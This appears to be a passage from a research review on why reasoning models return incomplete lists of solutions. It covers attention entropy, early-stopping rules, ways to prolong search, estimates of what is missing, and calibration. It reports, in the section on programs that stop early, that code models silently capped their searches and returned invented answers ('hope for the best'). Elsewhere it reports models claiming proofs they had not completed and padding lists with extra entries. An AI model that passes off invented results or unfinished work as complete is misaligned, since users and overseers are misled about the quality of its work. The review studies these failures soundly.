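The paper calls this score the average number of correct answers, although its formula divides by *K*. The programming score is above 1, which suggests that the score is a count.

Rewarding several answers helped on both tasks, but single-answer training did not make the model worse at giving several answers. On the medical task, single-answer training more than doubled the score. The first diagnosis was less accurate with the multi-answer reward, at 42%, compared with 50% for a model trained and tested on single answers.

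The medical prompt always asked for three diagnoses, so Puri and colleagues did not test whether either kind of training affects how a model decides that it has found all the answers, which is the decision that matters most for an incomplete list.

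## Measurements inside the model: attention and the signal to stop thinking

The evidence so far about why models stop comes from the text they write. With open models, researchers can also record quantities the model computes while it writes. Guan and colleagues used such measurements to support their explanation of incomplete lists, the cognitive-rigidity hypothesis. They propose that a model becomes overconfident when its "core reasoning layers" lock too early onto a single line of reasoning. The model then explores few alternatives but remains confident in the solutions it has.

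If this hypothesis is right, some internal measure of breadth should fall before the search is over, and fall more in runs that miss more solutions. Artificially increasing that breadth should raise recall. A model that skips one branch by mistake or reaches its output limit need not show this drop, so these predictions could help distinguish the hypothesis from other explanations.

Guan and colleagues also cite behavioural evidence. Short-chain models found almost no new solutions when told to recheck their answers. But long chains did little to reduce this kind of rigidity, since Qwen3-8B with thinking on added only 2.5% of the valid timetables when about 90% were still missing.

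It is also unclear how early models settle on an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that the predicted answer often stops changing early, with much of the reasoning still to come. In Hou and Tang's puzzles with six solutions, by contrast, models usually committed to one solution late in their reasoning. Both studies looked at a single answer per response. Settling early on a correct answer isn't a fault when the task needs only one.

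### Attention entropy

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. For the token at position *i*, a head gives every available token *j* a weight *a*ᵢⱼ, and the weights sum to 1. Guan and colleagues print no formula for attention entropy, but *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) gives the usual one:

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}.$$

If a head spreads its attention evenly over four tokens, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). If it puts 97% on one token and 1% on each of the other three, the entropy is about 0.17 nats.

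Guan and colleagues treat higher entropy as a sign of more diverse internal processing, but the formula measures how widely the model draws on earlier text, not how many solutions it is considering. A model doing an orderly depth-first search might focus on the one line of its notes that records the last untried option, so its entropy would be low at that moment even though its search was thorough.

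Guan and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and on, layer by layer. In layers 0 to 10, the entropies of the two settings started out different but quickly converged. In layers 15 to 30, which they call the core reasoning layers, entropy was higher with thinking on. Near layer 35, it was higher with thinking off.

They conclude that narrow attention in the core layers restricts exploration in short chains, while long chains let the model pursue other paths. The bold sentence introducing this result reverses it by attributing low entropy in the core layers to the less overconfident setting. The figure and the following text show higher entropy in that setting. This is probably a slip, but it concerns the paper's main finding about the model's internals.

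### Does the measurement support the hypothesis?

The comparison is correlational and covers one model with eight billion parameters. Turning thinking on changes the length and content of the text as well as recall, so any of these could explain the difference in attention. The less overconfident setting still missed most of the solutions. A closer test would check whether, within one setting, runs with higher entropy found more solutions.

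Length alone could produce the difference in the core layers. *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves that if a head's raw attention scores all lie between −*B* and *B*, its entropy over *n* tokens satisfies

$$H \ge \ln n - 2B.$$

The lower bound rises as the text gets longer. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves a related result, that attention must spread out as the number of items grows, and illustrates it with attention heads from Gemma 2B.

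Suppose the head in the earlier example still puts 97% of its attention on one token but spreads the other 3% evenly over 10,000 tokens instead of three. Its entropy rises from 0.17 to 0.41 nats, although its focus on the main token hasn't changed. A long chain of thought gives the model many more tokens to attend to, so higher entropy would be unsurprising even if the model explored no more widely.

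Length can't easily explain the whole pattern, because length alone should also raise entropy in the first and last layers. But the hypothesis depends on the core layers, where the difference is in the same direction as the effect of length. Measuring both settings after the same number of tokens would remove most of this problem. Dividing entropy by ln *n* would help less, because *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that even this ratio approaches its maximum of 1 as the text grows, if the attention scores stay within fixed limits.

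Layer averages can also hide differences between heads. *From Rigid to Dynamic* found that entropy stays almost zero in some heads and changes from token to token in others, so a few heads could move the average for a whole layer.

The reversal near layer 35 adds little support because the hypothesis did not predict it. Guan and colleagues interpret low entropy in the core layers as rigidity, but low entropy in the deepest layers as a decisive conclusion after wide exploration. They interpret the higher final entropy of short chains as late uncertainty, even though the same model's stated confidence in its short-chain answers was almost total. If entropy had also been lower for short chains in the deepest layers, they could have counted that as further rigidity.

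### The end-of-thinking token

Other researchers have studied the decision to stop more directly. With an open model, anyone can read the probability of the end-of-thinking token long before the model writes it. Most of this research aims to reduce "overthinking", in which a model keeps reasoning after it has reached its answer. The extra text takes time and costs money, and the model sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

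In *SyncThink* (2026), Li, Cai and colleagues tracked how the token that signals the end of thinking ranked among all the tokens the model could write next. Its rank dropped below 10,000th as the model restated the problem, then recovered to about 1,000th as the model found an approach. It fluctuated between about 100th and 1,000th during the main reasoning and finally climbed to first. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, cutting the reasoning off at about 60% of its length gave nearly full accuracy, even though the token still ranked around 1,000th at that point.

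Their method ends the reasoning at step *t* if the token's rank is no greater than about

$$t\,e^{-0.8H_t},$$

where *H*ₜ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty about what to write next. At step 500 with an entropy of 2 nats, for example, the token only has to be among the 100 or so most probable. The limit loosens as the reasoning gets longer, up to a cap.

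With a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the method used about 670 tokens per problem instead of 2,141. Average accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 61.2% for full reasoning.

| Benchmark | No reasoning | Full reasoning | SyncThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.3% | 61.2% | 59.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8% | 30.3% | 38.4% |
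| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 61.2% | 65.9% | 63.0% |

The gain came entirely from GPQA, where full reasoning did worse than no reasoning. GPQA responses averaged 5,444 tokens with a limit of 8,192, so the limit may have cut some off. On MMLU and BBH, where full reasoning clearly helped, stopping early lowered scores by two to three points.

Li, Cai and colleagues chose this token partly because the model, when writing an answer, attended mostly to it in a deep layer and very little to the reasoning. This could help explain the low final entropy that Guan and colleagues found with thinking on, although the two studies used different models. The main example of this attention pattern, however, was a school mathematics problem with a short answer. To write out 50 timetables, a model would presumably have to draw on the reasoning where it found them.

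### Comparing stopping with continuing

Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, compared the end-of-thinking token with its strongest competitor. At the end of each sentence, their method takes the most probable other token *y*\* and stops the reasoning if

$$\ln\frac{p(y^*)}{p(\text{end of thinking})} \le \tau.$$

For most models they set *τ* to 0.1, so stopping must be at least 90% as probable as the best continuation.

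They first measured how much an ideal stopping rule could help. They forced Qwen3-4B-Thinking to answer after every sentence of its reasoning, then used the correct answer, which would not be available in practice, to choose the best stopping point. Average accuracy rose by 8% and the amount of reasoning fell by 72%. ThinkBrake itself cut reasoning on mathematics and science problems by an average of 8% to 30%, depending on the model. Average accuracy changed by no more than half a point for four of the six models, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost about 10 points on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and 13 on the 2025 one.

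Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that a single next-token probability understates a model's readiness to stop. Their search method keeps several partial chains of reasoning at once and favours those with the highest average log-probability per token. In the favoured chains, the end-of-thinking token usually ranked first when it appeared. On 100 mathematics problems, following four chains at once raised accuracy from 84% to 92% and shortened responses from 3,419 to 2,609 tokens.

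Huang and colleagues conclude that models have an implicit signal for when to stop but that ordinary sampling hides it. Their results show at least that models give high probability to some short, correct chains of reasoning that sampling often misses. When they used a version of their method, SAGE, to supply examples during reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's average response length on a standard mathematics benchmark fell from 5,640 to 3,015 tokens without a loss of accuracy.

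### The first arrival of an answer

*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) defines the best stopping point in hindsight as the place where the model first derives its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Another language model located this point in thousands of completed chains of thought. The original model's token-level confidence, averaged over many chains, spiked there. The words "hmm" and "okay" were more common before that point, and "another" was more common after it.

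They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal state to predict, at every token, whether the model had reached the answer. The reasoning ends when most of the last ten predictions are positive. This method shortened the reasoning by an average of 14% to 55% on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. For Qwen3-8B, it came close to the ideal determined in hindsight.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, had much less success with the method. They tested ten early-stopping methods on five models and retrained TERMINATOR for each model. On mathematics and science problems, an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.6% with TERMINATOR, 74.9% with full reasoning and 29.7% with no reasoning. Their training data and way of labelling stopping points differed from the original's, so this isn't an exact replication,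 but it suggests that the classifier is sensitive to how it is trained.

Their audit does support the claim that models overthink. They cut reasoning off at random points and generated eight answers from each point. Accuracy sometimes fell at later points by more than chance would explain. But none of the ten methods reliably found the right place to stop.

An answer that stays the same for a while is also poor evidence that the reasoning has finished. Some methods repeatedly ask a model for its current answer and stop its reasoning once the replies agree. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), Mo, Zhao and Geng tested 3,520 such rules on mathematics problems, and none met the criteria they had set in advance for saving tokens while preserving accuracy. With a rule that saved 32% of the tokens, about one stop in nine returned an answer that the model would later have abandoned.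 Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented a correction and 16 kept a correct answer that the model would have replaced with a wrong one.

Part of the reason is that asking for an answer forces the model to produce one. In the first tenth of the reasoning, two differently worded requests at the same point led to different answers 54% of the time. A rule called DEER, which uses the model's confidence in a trial answer, did meet the criteria, saving 28% of the tokens with a loss of as little as 0.3 percentage points. The failure of agreement as a signal therefore doesn't rule out early stopping in general.

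### Stopping rules and complete lists

All of these methods assume that little of value comes after the answer. That is often true when a problem has one answer, but when a task asks for every solution, the model has to keep searching after it finds a valid one.

In the ten-number puzzle, the depth-first search described earlier finds {14, 48} first. If TERMINATOR's classifier classified this as the arrival of the answer, the model would stop with a recall of 20%. The word "another", which Nagle and colleagues associate with reasoning after the answer, is also a natural way to start looking for the next solution.

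Retraining the classifier on complete lists would only partly help. The list would then be complete at the fifth subset, so the training labels would mark everything after it as unnecessary, including the two empty branches that the search still has to check.

ThinkBrake could stop a search that the model slightly prefers to continue. Suppose that, after writing a solution, a model gives 50% probability to a word that begins the next branch and 47% to the end-of-thinking token. With ordinary sampling, the model would continue about half the time. ThinkBrake would stop it every time, because the log-probability margin is only 0.06. SyncThink's limit loosens with length, which puts long searches at greater risk of stopping too early. Rules based on agreement could also stop a model too early while it works through branches that contain no solutions, because its list of solutions would stay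 the same.

In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the task is to find how many different values the expression 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 can take when brackets are added. The model correctly found four values and showed why there could be no others, but then decided to check all 14 ways of placing the brackets and wrongly answered 14. With ThinkBrake, it stopped at four. ThinkBrake only compares two probabilities, so it would apply the same test if the model had not shown that its list was complete.

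No published experiment appears to have applied one of these rules to a task that asks for every solution. The audit by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues uses only problems with a single final answer, multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and programs that must pass tests. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instructs the judge that grades reasoning not to reward "exhaustive enumeration once the answer is already derivable". This instruction makes sense for the problems in that study but would penalise the work that a complete list requires.

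Among the four main studies, the closest results come from Song and colleagues' tests of parallel function calls, in which a model must issue several commands to outside software in one response. On one set of these tests, ThinkBrake raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy from 93.5% to 95.5% but lowered a small DeepSeek model's from 52.5% to 42.0%. The scores do not distinguish missing calls from incorrect ones.

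In an experiment with long chains of thought on MuSoBench, Guan and colleagues inserted the end-of-thinking token after a set number of rounds of reflection and recorded the model's answer. Recall rose and confidence fell as they allowed more rounds, so stopping sooner made the model miss more solutions. However, they set the stopping points in advance, and a rule based on the model's own signals might choose better ones.

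Forcing a model to stop thinking doesn't always work either. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that after an end-of-thinking token was inserted, models sometimes kept reasoning in the answer and then wrote a second end-of-thinking token. Across two early-stopping methods, this happened in 1% to 3% of responses from Qwen3-14B but 23% to 34% of those from QwQ-32B. It happened less often when Koh and colleagues increased attention to the inserted token, which is evidence that attention plays a causal role. The cognitive-rigidity hypothesis still lacks evidence of this kind, because Guan and colleagues measured attention but did not alter it to see whether recall changed.

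These stopping rules can't explain the omissions in MuSoBench's main results, because the models there ended their own reasoning. The rules could matter more if developers train models to imitate them, as Song and colleagues did with Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They trained it on about 1,300 pairs of mathematics solutions to prefer the version that ThinkBrake had shortened. Its reasoning became 9% to 28% shorter on every benchmark they tried, including science questions and function calls, which the training had not covered. Accuracy mostly held up, but the tendency to stop sooner could also carry over to tasks that ask for every solution, where training that rewards a single answer may already discourage further search.

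## Ways of making a model keep searching

A model may miss solutions because it stops early, wrongly rules out a branch, or reaches its output limit. These causes need different remedies, so a change that recovers the missing solutions gives some evidence about why they were missing. Guan and colleagues tried four changes on MuSoBench: asking the model to recheck, adding rounds of reflection, hinting that solutions might be missing, and pooling many runs.

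### Rechecking, reflection and a hint

In the recheck experiment, the model could either reply that its answer needed no changes or print a full corrected list. The new correct solutions made up between 0.01% and 3.03% of all correct solutions, depending on the model and task.

| Model | Correct timetables kept | Wrong timetables dropped | New timetables, as a share of the true set |
|---|---|---|---|
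| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 43.15% | 65.22% | 0.19% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 53.13% | 81.83% | 2.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.77% | 98.86% | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.56% | 97.51% | 0.86% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 34.34% | 71.05% | 0.26% |
| o4-mini | 10.41% | 92.12% | 1.28% |

Rechecking probably lost more correct timetables than it added. Qwen3-8B with thinking on had found about 10% of the correct timetables. If it kept 53% of those and added another 2.5% of all correct timetables, its recall fell to about 8%.

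Reasoning models dropped a high share of their wrong timetables in the recheck, which Guan and colleagues interpret as a sign of flexible thinking. An empty second list would also score 100% for wrong timetables dropped, with 0% for correct ones kept and 0% for new ones, and DeepSeek-V3's results are close to that. Its second lists may have been nearly empty because it failed to reprint the first ones. The paper does not explain how it handled replies of "no change", so the scoring may also have counted them as empty lists. Either problem would make the recheck a poor test of whether a model can find more solutions.

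The reflection experiment described earlier gives clearer results. Recall rose and confidence fell as the researchers allowed more rounds before cutting off the reasoning. The model evidently found solutions in later rounds that it had missed in earlier ones. But the researchers always cut it off before it would have stopped by itself, so the experiment does not show whether the model stops too early on its own. Blocking the end-of-thinking token to make the model continue would test that directly.

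After a short-chain model gave its first answer, the researchers appended "Wait, there may be other solutions." This raised precision and recall. Calibration improved slightly on TimeTabling but not on SubsetSum.

The wording may explain why the hint helped more than the recheck. The recheck prompt draws attention to the answers already listed, lets the model finish by reporting no change, and requires it to reprint the whole list if it adds anything. The hint points to solutions missing from the list and doesn't give the model the option of reporting no change. If this difference in wording explains the result, the models could already find more solutions than they returned, which fits early stopping better than inability. The evidence is limited, though, because the paper reports the two experiments with different measures and never compares the prompts directly.

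The hint that "there may be other solutions" also gives the model information, and it was usually good advice on MuSoBench because most first lists were incomplete. Guan and colleagues did not report how models responded when their list was already complete. Pressing a model for more answers can produce wrong ones. *Padding to k* (2026) found that open-weight models pad the lists they extract from documents when the output format sets a minimum number of entries. Precision was low even when the prompt asked for "up to" three or five items. Eight models together had a recall of 80% but a precision of 48%, with an average of 1.6 extra entries per list.

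A prompt can give the model a procedure instead of a hint. *FIRE* (2026) includes a rule for AI agents on tasks that require every valid answer, each on a separate line. When the agent tries to finish, the software prompts it to list all the candidates and test each one. An agent that has already done this can stop without adding anything.

### Pooling 32 runs

Guan and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, 32 times on each problem. One method of combining the runs merged all the distinct answers and weighted their confidence by how often they appeared. Another kept only the run with the median stated confidence.

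| Task and method | Precision | Recall | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeTabling, one run | 54.88% | 9.99% | 77.23% |
| TimeTabling, median-confidence run | 59.10% | 19.81% | 81.13% |
| TimeTabling, merged answers | 74.04% | 49.55% | 64.32% |
| SubsetSum, one run | 85.98% | 21.24% | 68.31% |
| SubsetSum, median-confidence run | 92.13% | 33.33% | 71.68% |
| SubsetSum, merged answers | 72.75% | 51.40% | 65.43% |

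Merging the lists from separate runs raised recall to about half on both tasks, so the model could find many of the solutions that a single run missed. This doesn't show why a single run missed them, since the runs may have stopped at different points or skipped different branches. Each run had its own limit of 20,480 tokens, so the merged list could be far longer than any one response.

The gain is small for 32 runs. If every timetable had a 9.99% chance of appearing in each run, independently of the other runs, the merged lists would contain about 97% of them. For SubsetSum, the same calculation gives nearly 100%. Either the runs kept returning the same solutions, or almost every run failed on some of the problems. The experiments used a temperature of 0.2 unless otherwise noted, which would make the runs similar. Hou and Tang got more varied single answers by shuffling the puzzle or specifying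 a random search order, and these methods might also reduce the overlap between runs.

Merging runs also collects their mistakes, and precision on SubsetSum fell by 13 points. On TimeTabling, it unexpectedly rose by 19. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the number of distinct correct timetables grew about fivefold, and the number of distinct wrong ones only about twofold. Precision may have risen because the runs repeated the same mistakes, or because blank responses lowered the average for single runs. In these tasks, a short program can restore lost precision by checking each answer and removing the wrong ones.

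After merging, ECE fell to 64.32%, which the paper counts as better calibration. Average recall was 49.55%, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 50.45%. On some problems, the merged confidence must therefore have been well below recall. Weighting by frequency could cause this, since it gives low confidence to a correct solution that only a few runs found.

### Estimating what is missing from the overlap

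Outside a benchmark, nobody has the full solution set to compare with the merged list. The overlap between runs can still provide an estimate of its size. Suppose one run finds six correct solutions, another finds five, and three appear in both. The second run found three of the first run's six, so its recall was perhaps one half. If five solutions are half of the total, there are ten. In general, for runs that find *n*₁ and *n*₂ solutions with *m* in common, the estimate is

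$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

The two runs found eight different solutions between them, so about two are still missing.

Ecologists developed this method to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then seeing how many turn up in a second catch. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a paper on counting deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists the method's four assumptions: the population doesn't change between samples, every member is equally likely to appear, the samples are independent, and the researcher matches members correctly. A puzzle's solutions don't change, and it is easy to check whether two subsets of numbers are the same. The assumptions of equal chances and independence are much less likely to hold for a language model.

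Suppose a puzzle has ten solutions, and each run has a 90% chance of finding each of five easy ones but only a 10% chance of finding each of five hard ones. Each run finds five solutions on average, and two runs have an average of 5 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.01, or 4.1, solutions in common. The estimated total is then 5 × 5 / 4.1, or about 6.1. Together the two runs have found about 5.9 solutions, so the list looks nearly complete even though about four are missing.

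More generally, if solution *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of appearing in a run, two independent runs give an estimate of roughly

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i p_i\right)^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

This equals the true number of solutions when all the probabilities are equal and is lower otherwise. It has the same form as the effective number of solutions that Hou and Tang used to measure variety, so it mostly counts the solutions the model favours.

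The estimate is worst when runs search in the same order and stop at the same place. If two runs on the ten-number puzzle both return its first three solutions, the formula gives 3 × 3 / 3 = 3, suggesting that none are missing. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes the same problem in a 1998 attempt to estimate the web's size from the overlap of six search engines. The engines tended to index the same pages, so the result was only a lower bound. Showing the model its first list and asking for different solutions would make the estimate too high, because the lists would overlap less or not at all.

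With more runs, the number of solutions that have appeared only once is informative. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives a formula for repeated requests for a single answer. If *n* answers contain *k* different ones, and *f*₁ of those appeared exactly once, the estimated total is

$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}.$$

For example, if 20 answers contain six different solutions, four of which appeared only once, the estimate is 6 × 20 / 16, or 7.5. If every solution has appeared at least twice, the estimate equals the number already found.

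Several researchers have applied estimates of this kind to collections whose true size is unknown. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) used the share of repeats to estimate that one prompt could draw on a pool of about 3,700 ideas. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), Li, Xin and colleagues asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and 3,000 times for 50 diseases. They checked the names against reference sources, merged duplicates, and used the number of rarely repeated items to predict how many distinct items a hundred times as many answers would contain. GPT-4o named 702 theorems, and the estimated total was 1,189.

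Li, Xin and colleagues conclude that models typically express 20% to 50% of what they know, although 21 of the 36 ratios in their table of theorems and diseases are above 50%. Some of their estimates also contradict each other. For example, they estimate that one Mistral model knows 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 human diseases in total. Their theorem estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash contain the same kind of contradiction. Extrapolating a hundred times beyond the data is evidently unreliable.

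These estimates also depend on how the answers were obtained. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) searched for useful prompt fragments, drawn partly from language models, and estimated how many they had not yet found. They warn that their estimate tends to be too low and covers only fragments that the same sampling process could still find. A similar estimate for a puzzle would exclude any solution in a branch that the model always rules out.

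An estimate can also serve as a stopping rule. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, estimate the probability that the correct answer is not among those a model has given so far, and stop asking when another request would reduce it too little. This suits questions with one correct answer, but it can stop too early when the goal is a complete list, because a solution that the model gives 1% of the time adds very little to that probability, even if it is one of only five.

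A few runs without a new solution are weak evidence that a list is complete. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) gives an example in which 21 possible meanings have not yet appeared, and each has a 1% chance of appearing in any given answer. Five more answers would reveal only about one of them on average.

MuSoBench would be a good place to test estimates of how many solutions are missing based on the overlap between runs, because the true number of solutions is known. Guan and colleagues already have 32 runs per problem, but they don't report such an estimate.

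### Separate prompts, checks and loops

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* introduces EVE, a method that divides list-making into extraction, validation and enumeration. The model first receives up to four differently worded prompts for the complete list, and EVE merges the answers. The model then answers up to four separate questions about each candidate, and EVE keeps the candidates that a majority of the answers support. Finally, an ordinary program combines the remaining items in every possible way.

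The test used 100 patents describing technical systems. Four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had to find components such as sensors and actuators.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One extraction prompt | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Two extraction prompts | 87.8% | 33.1% |
| Four extraction prompts | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| Four extraction prompts and four checks | 81.4% | 73.8% |

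If each prompt had independently found 65.6% of the components, two prompts would have found 88% and four would have found almost 99%. Two prompts did find 88%, but four found only 92%. Every prompt apparently tended to miss the remaining components.

The checks removed most of the wrong entries but also some correct ones, which lowered recall by about 11 points. The complete method still beat a single prompt by about 16 points in both recall and precision. (The paper's figures of 24% and 29% are relative gains.) This fits the earlier finding that models are better at judging candidates than at listing them. Some of the wrong entries were different names for the same component, a problem that doesn't arise with subsets of numbers.

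The enumeration step used the components to list ways a control system could become unsafe. When the models wrote the list themselves, they produced an average of four cases per patent. A nested loop that went through every combination of sensor, controller, actuator and type of unsafe action produced 111.

The loop skips no combinations, but if a sensor is missing, every case that involves it will be missing too. If the method found 81.4% of each of the three types of component, and the errors were independent, the output would contain only about 54% of the valid combinations. The paper reports the number of cases but not how many were correct, so the increase from four to 111 doesn't measure recall.

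### Programs that stop before the search is finished

For a puzzle like those in MuSoBench, a model can write a program to do the whole search. In the experiments described earlier, models wrote simple word rules as code almost perfectly. A backtracking program can run until it has no branches left, but the model also writes the program's stopping rule and could make it stop too early.

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 write programs for 100 kinds of combinatorial problem, with 4,577 instances in total. Each task required one valid or optimal solution, so the study did not measure what share of all solutions the programs found. But a program still needs a complete search to prove that a solution is optimal or that none exists, because it has to rule out the alternatives.

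The models often wrote time limits into their code, which would have cut searches short without warning, so the researchers had to forbid this in the prompt. Some programs written in plain Python still limited the number of steps and returned an invented answer when they reached the limit. For a puzzle about fitting squares into a larger square, GPT-5.3-Codex's program stopped after at most 200,000 steps and placed every square in the same corner. DeepSeek-V3.2's program for a chess puzzle tried 20 random starting points, then returned an arbitrary path with the comment "hope for the best".

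Asking for a faster program could make the search less complete. Wang, Song and colleagues asked for faster Python programs and found signs in 16.2% of them that the model had switched to an incomplete search or dropped an exhaustive one. In the worst case, a number-grid puzzle, GPT-5.3-Codex removed the part of the program that tried every arrangement of small grids, and the share of instances solved correctly fell from 82.6% to 8.7%.

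On average, programs with these signs did slightly better than the originals for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and worse for DeepSeek-V3.2. An incomplete search can be sensible when one solution is enough. It is much riskier when the task is to find all of them, because a program that jumps between promising arrangements cannot determine when it has found the last one.

These programs show that early stopping can occur without a long chain of thought or an output limit on the list, but they don't show that the same mechanism is responsible in both cases. Programmers often set time limits to keep a program from running indefinitely, and the researchers encouraged shortcuts by sending back programs that took too long on a test instance.

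A model can avoid some of these problems by describing the variables and rules to an established constraint solver, which then carries out the search. When not asked for speed, the three models solved 43.9% to 71.6% of the instances using the solver's Python interface, compared with 29.1% to 63.4% in plain Python. Valid but suboptimal answers almost disappeared, because the solver either proved that a solution was the best or ran out of time.

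The solver can search thoroughly and still return wrong solutions if the problem was translated incorrectly into formal rules. In a manual audit, the wrong solutions came from translation mistakes such as leaving out a constraint. Some standard ways of speeding up a solver would also leave solutions out of a complete list. Symmetry breaking, one of the techniques suggested in the prompts that asked for speed, removes solutions that are mirror images or rotations of others. The eight-queens chess puzzle has 92 solutions, but only 12 if reflections and rotations count as the same.

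### Training a model to give several answers with confidences

Training could make a model more likely to give several answers without a hint or repeated runs. Puri and colleagues' multi-answer reward, described earlier, gives credit for each correct answer in a set of fixed size. The resulting responses also overlap less. Ten responses with three medical diagnoses each contained about eight different diagnoses in total, while thirty responses with one diagnosis each contained about four.

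A second version of the training also asks for a confidence figure for each answer. If answer *i* has confidence *q*ᵢ, and *c*ᵢ is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the reward for *K* answers is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2.$$

The second part penalises confidence in a wrong answer and doubt about a correct one. A wrong answer with a confidence of zero receives no penalty, so a model that has to give three answers but has found only two can guess the third and report zero confidence in it.

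On the medical task, this version lowered the calibration error for whole sets from 0.13 to 0.02, while the average number of correct diagnoses fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. On the programming task, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. On trivia questions with some of the evidence removed, it fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. The model tended to make its confidences on these questions add up to 100%, even though most of its sets did not contain the correct answer.

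The confidence for a whole set is the probability that at least one of its answers is correct. When several answers can be correct, Puri and colleagues calculate it as

$$q_{\text{set}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-q_i).$$

Confidences of 40%, 30% and 30% therefore give 71% for the set. This figure does not account for answers outside the set. A model that returned only {14, 48} for the ten-number puzzle, with 100% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated by this measure but would have a recall of only 20%.

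## How well reasoning models judge their own answers

Most research on confidence in language models uses questions with one answer, where a confidence figure can only refer to correctness. For a list, the gap between confidence and recall combines errors about correctness with errors about completeness:

$$\text{conf}-\text{recall}=(\text{conf}-\text{precision})+(\text{precision}-\text{recall}).$$

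The first bracket is overconfidence about the entries on the list. The second is the extra error if the confidence figure was meant to cover omissions too. For the model that listed three of the five correct subsets and reported 95% confidence, the first bracket is −5 points and the second is 40. Studies of single answers measure only the first bracket, so a model could score perfectly in all of them and still be badly overconfident about completeness.

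*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, March 2025) found that reasoning models were overconfident about the correctness of their answers. The models attempted the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. Most earned less than 5% of the marks, but they almost always claimed to have solved the problems.

The 2025 scores are out of date because models have since gone from failing olympiad problems to solving research problems, but greater ability doesn't by itself show that models have become better at recognising their failures. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, so a strong model can still present a faulty proof as finished.

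### Evidence that reasoning helps

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with chat models from the same four families. They used 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets and four harder multiple-choice sets. They prompted each model to work out an answer, consider how sure it was, and choose one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

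The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy can't explain all of this. On one trivia set, GLM-Z1 answered fewer questions correctly than its chat counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246). An ECE of 0.1 means an average gap of 10 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

In the results tables, QwQ and Qwen3 with its thinking mode on have identical scores, to three decimal places, on all six question sets. One model's figures were probably copied into the other's row. This matters because the Qwen3 pair is the only one in which both sides of the comparison share weights.

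Fortunately, Yoon and colleagues also varied the reasoning within a single model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They had GPT-4.1 edit the model's reasoning to remove one feature at a time, then asked the model to answer on the basis of the edited text. These are the results on TriviaQA, one of the trivia sets:

| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 |
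| Without phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" | 72.6% | 0.109 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 |

Removing the alternative answers from the reasoning left accuracy unchanged but made the model's calibration about as poor as it was with no reasoning. The edited text contained only the steps that supported the final answer, so the model's higher confidence in that answer is unsurprising. Removing the passage in which the model assessed its confidence had much less effect. Reasoning apparently improves calibration mainly because the model tries other answers.

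When Yoon and colleagues added the word "Wait" to make the models reason beyond their usual stopping point, calibration did not reliably improve further.

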